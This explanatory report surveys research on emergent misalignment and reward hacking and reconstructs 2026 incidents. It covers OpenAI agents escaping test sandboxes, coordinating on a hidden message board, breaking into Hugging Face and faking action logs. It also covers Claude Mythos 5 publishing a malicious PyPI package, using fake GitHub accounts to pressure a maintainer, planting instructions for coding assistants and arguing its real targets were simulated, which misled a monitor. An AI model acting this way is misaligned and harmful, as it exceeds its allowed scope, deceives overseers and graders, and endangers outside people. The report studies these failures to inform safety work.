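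In this study, the original method of training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models. Yet the same models had shifted by 0.18 towards discriminatory answers, and deception rose in every model. Domingues and colleagues found that a single rate gives a fair idea of how much a model has changed but a poor idea of how it has changed.

Some of the apparent malice could also be confusion. In all eight models, training on bad examples made answers less coherent on average, and the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by more than 26 percentage points. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before counting, which leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research of this kind needs stronger evidence before anyone uses it to make decisions about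 releasing or regulating models. But confusion can't explain all of the apparent malice. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same prompts, they found almost no misalignment.

One objection is that the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost vanished. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice was unrelated to the original fault.

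Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar recovery in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, and then 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model against a second round of bad training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the training data.

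Training on good examples can also hide the effect without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, or on bad examples followed by good ones, then tested them with and without a cue reminiscent of the bad examples.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
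| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | Answer in the form of program text | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Answer in the form of program text | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row is fairly good news, because the remaining effect, 0.41%, is much smaller than the original. The middle row is more worrying, because bad examples in real training data are normally scattered among good ones, and a developer who tested that model only with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

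### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If narrow training in bad conduct can strengthen a villainous character in a model, narrow training in good conduct might strengthen a better one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. They then compared it with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of good conduct and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was about nine percentage points higher.

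For a stricter test, they trained a model using only conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated a good deal. The model with the full range of traits also held up better than the comparison model when the researchers later trained it to give unsafe medical advice. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Training a model on examples based on written ethical principles made it safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had left out of the training.

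This is a point in favour of the optimists, and it bears on the claim that nothing necessarily restrains an AI system. Companies already train for good conduct, and some of what they teach evidently carries over to situations they did not think of. It is less clear how far it carries over. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, partly with its own unpublished tests, and all the tests covered situations that somebody had already thought to test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* warns that training a model directly on the situations in a test can stop the bad behaviour there without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

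### From cheating to sabotage

No company would train its product on thousands of deliberate security holes, but reward hacking arises unintentionally in ordinary training. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a November 2025 Anthropic study used real programming tasks from Claude's development to examine what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated, but it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and to pretend to share its developers' aims. In one chain of thought, it wrote that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, and decided to tell the user that it wanted to help people. When the researchers had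 it work on code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in conversation but not when programming.

Anthropic then told the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed far less of the other misconduct. Strict warnings against cheating made the misconduct worse. The invented numbers about the malicious assistant help to explain why. Like writing insecure code for a class, cheating with permission is almost no evidence of bad character, but cheating despite a ban is stronger evidence. If a ban made a helpful assistant misbehave a tenth as often and had no effect on a malicious one, the probability of malice after a single offence would rise from 83% to 98%. A warning therefore backfires if training rewards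 cheating and the model cheats anyway.

Attempts to repeat the study in 2026 gave mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and giving them permission to cheat prevented this. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the permission beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged, but after learning to cheat, it was *more* misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs are evidently a poor guide to how further training will change it.

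At Britain's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom got other open models to cheat but found little misalignment on most of their tests, as they report in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*. Prompts that permitted cheating had no measurable benefit, and one that encouraged it had the highest average rate of misalignment, though the margins of error were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports cheating without severe misconduct. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks gave no malicious answers to their main questions, but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model behave worse in other ways, but it does not do so reliably.

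Giving a model permission to behave badly during training also has side effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called it a malicious assistant, which explained the bad code. The model then behaved well without instructions, but gave misaligned answers when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Making the training more like Anthropic's reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that more complex bad traits need more detailed permission, which developers can't write unless they know roughly what they are trying to prevent.

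In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated hacking tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It would also give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. Before the training, it had never made an unauthorised attack.

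Unlike the hostile model in the insecure-code experiment, this one behaved well when there was no sign of a grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage their work. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to score highly on the task at hand. This desire is closer than hostile remarks are to the unintended goal in the argument about AI turning on people, even though it lasted only as long as the task. It was also very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. The researchers had deliberately left in faults that Anthropic normally tries to remove, so the model shows what could happen without those precautions, not what Anthropic's released models are like. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to the real break-ins of that summer.

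## The Hugging Face intrusion: agents that would not give up on a test

In July 2026 OpenAI gave its models a hacking test on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Over the following days, agents running on those models got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had told them to do any of this. On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

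### From a missing file to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one identifies a software flaw that the agent has to use to reach a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not meant to use the internet or talk to one another, but they could all install programs from the same package store on OpenAI's network.

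The trouble began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed a data file it could not fetch. On 12 May it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and they began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

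Staff saw some of this. In late May, one internal team noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't learn how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

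By the next day, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details left exposed online and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used these and several previously unknown security flaws to run their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data before Hugging Face shut them out. Agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked the activity to the break-in Hugging Face had already announced. An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and Sol carried out the rest.

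### OpenAI's four explanations

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns. The first is reward hacking, which training had sometimes rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

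When OpenAI reviewed the agents' chains of thought, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. That fits the experiments in which reinforcement learning made models cheat more, though a rise during one run can't show how much these rewards mattered in July.

The second pattern is persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

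Many of these tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. OpenAI's models solved all but 22% of the tasks, perhaps because OpenAI's grader accepted the right string however an agent had obtained it. A person given an impossible exam question would normally say so and move on. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which suggests its earlier training hadn't taught them to do this reliably.

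The third pattern is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a job using an official messaging tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents without the tool. In training, an agent would sometimes leave a note for itself in a shared place, another agent would find it, and the two would start trading answers. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In July, agents used the board to continue one another's work. One agent that was running low on its allotted computing time handed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time left.

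Finally, agents took on goals from one another. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as permission and carried on, although the second had no more authority than the first. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped considering their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords for the group. Others read the board and declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Agents could also restrain one another. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and no email went out.

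### A rule that was not in force

Most of the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for full marks.

They carried on because they believed that the grader would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. This belief was reasonable, because ExploitGym's published paper describes such a check and the agents had been instructed that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check. Many agents spent days trying to satisfy or deceive the supposed check, and some kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the right string. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents were reasoning about how the test worked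 and got it wrong.

The mistake is evidence about what guided the agents. If they had been collecting passing scores by habit, they would have submitted the string. Instead, they changed their plans to fit a rule they had read about. This is closer to how Deep Blue pursued checkmate than to o3's habit of cheating when it could see a scoring program. The mistake also shows that an agent can cause harm while pursuing a reward, even when the harm doesn't help it get that reward.

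### What the agents were after

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had used the main board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
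|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main reason for roughly 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for roughly 30%. This differs from OpenAI's technical report, which mostly describes agents looking for solutions. The listed reasons don't include hostility to people. Most agents seem to have valued passwords and access as means to other things, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they wanted them for a hacking test, where passwords are unusually useful.

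A "reason" here is something an agent wrote before acting, and it may not be everything that drove the action. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that some popular accounts made the agents sound far too human, with phrases such as "giddy with excitement". But the investigators found behaviour that is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large allowance left was urged to end its run early as a test of the grader. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had little to lose because it thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing the answer. Other agents sacrificed more, or at least said they were acting for their "peers".

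Most agents whose reasoning the investigators examined on this point knew they were doing something unintended. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to. One thought reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no obvious way to report anything and didn't look for one.

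The agents were much more willing to deceive software than people. They developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, but a false record also misleads any person who reads it.

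These findings depend heavily on AI analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail. They found that Sol often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. This is a concern because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Future investigations may have even less evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its later model Astra and found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour.

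### Other cases at OpenAI

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an earlier episode, separate from the July intrusion, in which its agents cooperated without permission and wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover such events.

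Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe six more cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it kept for its own later use, including to ignore messages from developers. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up company earnings when it couldn't get the real figures. On two occasions, models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user. Agents in supposedly separate training tasks used the package store to trade answers, and a group of cooperating agents put a workbook online despite instructions to use only local files. These cases are much less serious than the intrusion, but they show several of the same behaviours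 in other kinds of work, some of it unrelated to hacking.

### Was it only bad security?

Haldar sees the intrusion as a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Kapoor and Narayanan likewise see the year's incidents as mainly security problems. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* similarly contrasts the headlines about rogue AI with a plainer story about two models taking a hacking test. There are good reasons for this view. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, left them a flawed shared package store, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have cautioned that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents.

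OpenAI's own tests support them. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and staff had already decided not to stop the test in June.

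A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved very little, because the attack depended on many agents sharing what they found. But a company that ran a hundred times as many agents could have 700 attackers again. The reduction is therefore a strong reason to keep safeguards on during tests, but weaker evidence that the underlying tendency no longer matters.

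LeCun's view that the agents did what people had asked of them is harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, and told them that no other method would count. Poor security explains how they got out, but not why they then attacked a company unconnected to the test, after writing that doing so was outside their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

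OpenAI's technical report calls the intrusion an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The full combination may be rare, but each part is common. Ordinary tasks often turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a website is down, which is how the first message board began. Companies want persistent agents because they finish long jobs, and cooperative agents because they finish them faster.

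The case best supports the wider argument's claim that AI systems can do harm without malice. Agents broke into Hugging Face because its servers might have held something useful for a test. The case also supports the premise about unforeseen abilities, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and did not expect agents to chain together unknown flaws to escape. The evidence on restraint is mixed, because concern for outsiders stopped a few agents and one email, but not the attack. The harm was also far smaller than the argument warns about. After Hugging Face cancelled the passwords, one agent decided to wait for access to come back, while another told the board that its password no longer worked.

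### An accident or a wrong goal?

Some researchers expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The best case for this view is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme published six months before the intrusion. *The Hot Mess of AI* splits a model's errors into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers scatter around that average when it attempts the same task repeatedly. With squared errors, the total is bias² + variance. The paper calls the share due to variance *error-incoherence*.

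Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but because its answers average 10, all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A third model outputs 11 or 15 equally often. Its bias² is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or 31%. A system with a steady wrong goal should resemble the first model, and one that is merely erratic should resemble the second.

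Hägele and colleagues measured this on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, even when comparing attempts at the same question. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time. One would expect a model with a settled wish to stay on to answer more consistently. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they were sometimes less consistent.

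In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming at it over many steps. If AI agents generally learn this way, a very capable system might do serious damage by blundering but would be less likely to carry out a long plan against people.

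*Incoherent* has a narrow, technical meaning here. A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity switch between this meaning and the ordinary one. A student who guesses differently each time at a hard exam question may still be trying steadily to pass. Scattered errors can therefore come from a steady aim combined with limited skill, and the measure does not always distinguish this from having no aim.

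The intrusion involved much of the disorder that the paper describes. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and impersonated one another by mistake. One asked for objections to a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for replies, and went ahead when none came. An experiment meant to restart one agent's computer seems to have permanently ended that agent's run. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way round the check they believed existed. METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much was a distraction.

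Their choice of whether to attack was far more consistent, at least among agents that already knew one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The paper's formula applies to this choice if an attack counts as 1 and the intended behaviour, no attack, counts as 0. If a share *p* of agents attack, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, so the incoherence is 1 − *p*, or less than 10% for this group, although the agents influenced one another and so were not independent attempts like those in the paper's experiments.

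Incoherence is much higher when measured across all the agents in the test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and even if there were only 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, which gives an incoherence of at least 96%. Many of the others had tasks they could solve, or never came across the board. Whether an agent got involved depended a good deal on chance, but what it did afterwards was fairly predictable. The low chance of involvement can reassure someone deciding whether to trust a single agent with a single job, but someone running many thousands has to plan for what the agents that do get involved are likely to do.

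Hägele and colleagues also allow for a case like this one. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks were reasonably well specified, but they say that bias could come to dominate as models improve if objectives are badly specified. OpenAI found a fault of this kind: its training had sometimes rewarded break-ins. The paper suggests combining many attempts to reduce scattered errors, because averaging reduces variance, but averaging does not reduce bias. The 1,200 agents on the board were in effect many attempts, and they often corrected one another about technical details. But they had read the same paper and received the same kind of instructions, and they shared the same mistaken belief about how the grader worked.

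## Claude Mythos 5: attacks on people it could recognise as real

Anthropic has withdrawn its first explanation for three break-ins by its Claude models during hacking tests. On 30 July 2026 it said, roughly, that the models had mistaken the strangers they attacked for part of the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published malicious software "believing it was part of a simulation". Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

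By then, Britain's AISI had caught the same model trying to trick a real programmer. Both organisations then tested whether a model that can recognise an action as harmful will refrain from it.

### A package that 15 systems installed

Anthropic's case began with a test in which Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model read in a document that someone at the company regularly installed a certain package from PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. PyPI had no package of that name, so the model set out to publish a malicious one and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended this solution, though it would have been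 plausible on an imitation of PyPI.

The model spent most of the session trying to get an account on the real PyPI. It tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published three versions of the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another.

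To test whether the model could have known that all this was real, Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result, without the rest of the record, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read only about 1% of them that way. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest. At one point it wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet" and that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would not be okay. It then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

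Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic uses the term *recklessness* for the model's willingness to keep working on its task when this could cause harm.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They reviewed the test, in which AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its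 43 runs.

The most serious case involved an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to one another's work. Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code, then created several fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. It also hid instructions where it expected programmers' AI assistants to read and follow them. Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to deceive people, whereas METR had found OpenAI's agents much more willing to deceive software than people.

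The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

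AISI's test was more permissive than the conditions ordinary users work under. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent the impression that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the attacks. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain them, because in some runs the agent attacked outsiders despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of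 them with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access.

### Sixteen edits to the model's notes

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested AISI's version of the innocent explanation, which is that Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. If that were true, better information should have stopped the attack.

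Their experiment used the model's notes to itself. A long job produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 proposed the malicious change. The summary called the real people on GitHub "personas", and the researchers changed this to "people". They then wrote 16 edits that made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. One edit added that a GitHub account was older than the exercise, and another added a warning that the attack would affect real people.

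The researchers gave Mythos 5 summaries with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 of these edits, and ran 25 trials at each level. In each trial, it continued its task for up to 50 turns while another AI model, with no internet access, made up the responses from GitHub and other websites. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

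After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the people were real and told the model to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 out of 25 is much too large to be due to chance.

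The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every trial ended with an attempt to plant malicious code. The edited summary also still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so Mythos 5 was working from notes that contradicted themselves. A careful person who found such notes would stop and check before doing anything to the maintainer. The edits had even removed much of the practical reason for the attack. According to one of them, nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not reach the hidden string. Mythos 5 therefore does not seem to have been coldly choosing the best route to its target.

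Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5, a more recent Anthropic model, did not attack. However, the size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but little or none in the other models. Some of the answers about harm may therefore have been cautious replies to an alarming question, rather than signs that the model had recognised the maintainer as a real person.

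### A warning that worked

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on the package case. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, and changed the latest information from its tools. When they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, whichever evidence it was given. In one continuation, it wrote that PyPI looked real or was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

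The researchers then inserted one line stating that the system was live on the public internet, not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 edits made no difference, but the position of the warning probably explains much of that. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table gives the share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped at once, grouped by how much the model had done since reading the message.

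| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic had put its decisive line immediately before the model's next step, whereas AISI scattered its edits through a long summary. AISI's "DO NOT ATTACK" section came at the end of the summary, so its position may have helped as much as its bluntness. The two teams also measured different things. AISI counted any continued attack, including preparation, over up to 50 turns, and Anthropic counted uploads over five turns.

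If this is right, the results fit together fairly well. Mythos 5 responds to a plain warning it has just read, but the warning affects it less as its own activity accumulates. That is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone for ten hours or more, as the agents in Anthropic's cases did, because its user would normally state the limits once, at the start.

### How the model argued that its targets were fake

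AISI also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers and those of other models. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the testers had planted the project as bait, but many programmers use Claude and keep such a file.

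AISI regards the file as no evidence. That may be slightly too strict, since bait for an AI-assisted attack would be especially likely to contain such a file, but the file still can't support the conclusion. Suppose one in 1,000 of the projects the model might find by searching GitHub was bait, and all the bait and a fifth of the real projects contained such a file. Finding the file would then raise the probability that a project was bait from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

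Other arguments were worse. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it really was 2026. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a responsible test would never authorise an attack on an outsider. This treats the fact that the attack would be wrong as evidence that it is harmless. The argument would make sense if the testers had told Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, but the model had found the project by itself.

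All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the convenient conclusion. If the model had been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. It became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. An AI grader judged that the new information in these runs counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 cases, and in favour of a link in one.

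Anthropic saw the same drift in the package case. When its researchers paused the record shortly after the model committed to its plan and questioned it, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this. The way they asked also mattered a little. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers said its operators would not read the answer.

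When Mythos 5 admitted that harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Even an accurate estimate of 5% would have been a poor excuse, because an agent that attacks whenever it is 95% sure that its target is simulated will hit a real target about once in 20 attacks.

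This kind of reasoning can also mislead the people and programs meant to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records afterwards, on the package case. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it read the chain of thought and concluded that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the chain of thought and showed it only the actions, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the behaviour.

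### Other break-ins by Claude

Three other Claude models broke into real systems during tests by the same outside partner. Opus 4.7's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. The model found the company's website, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack.

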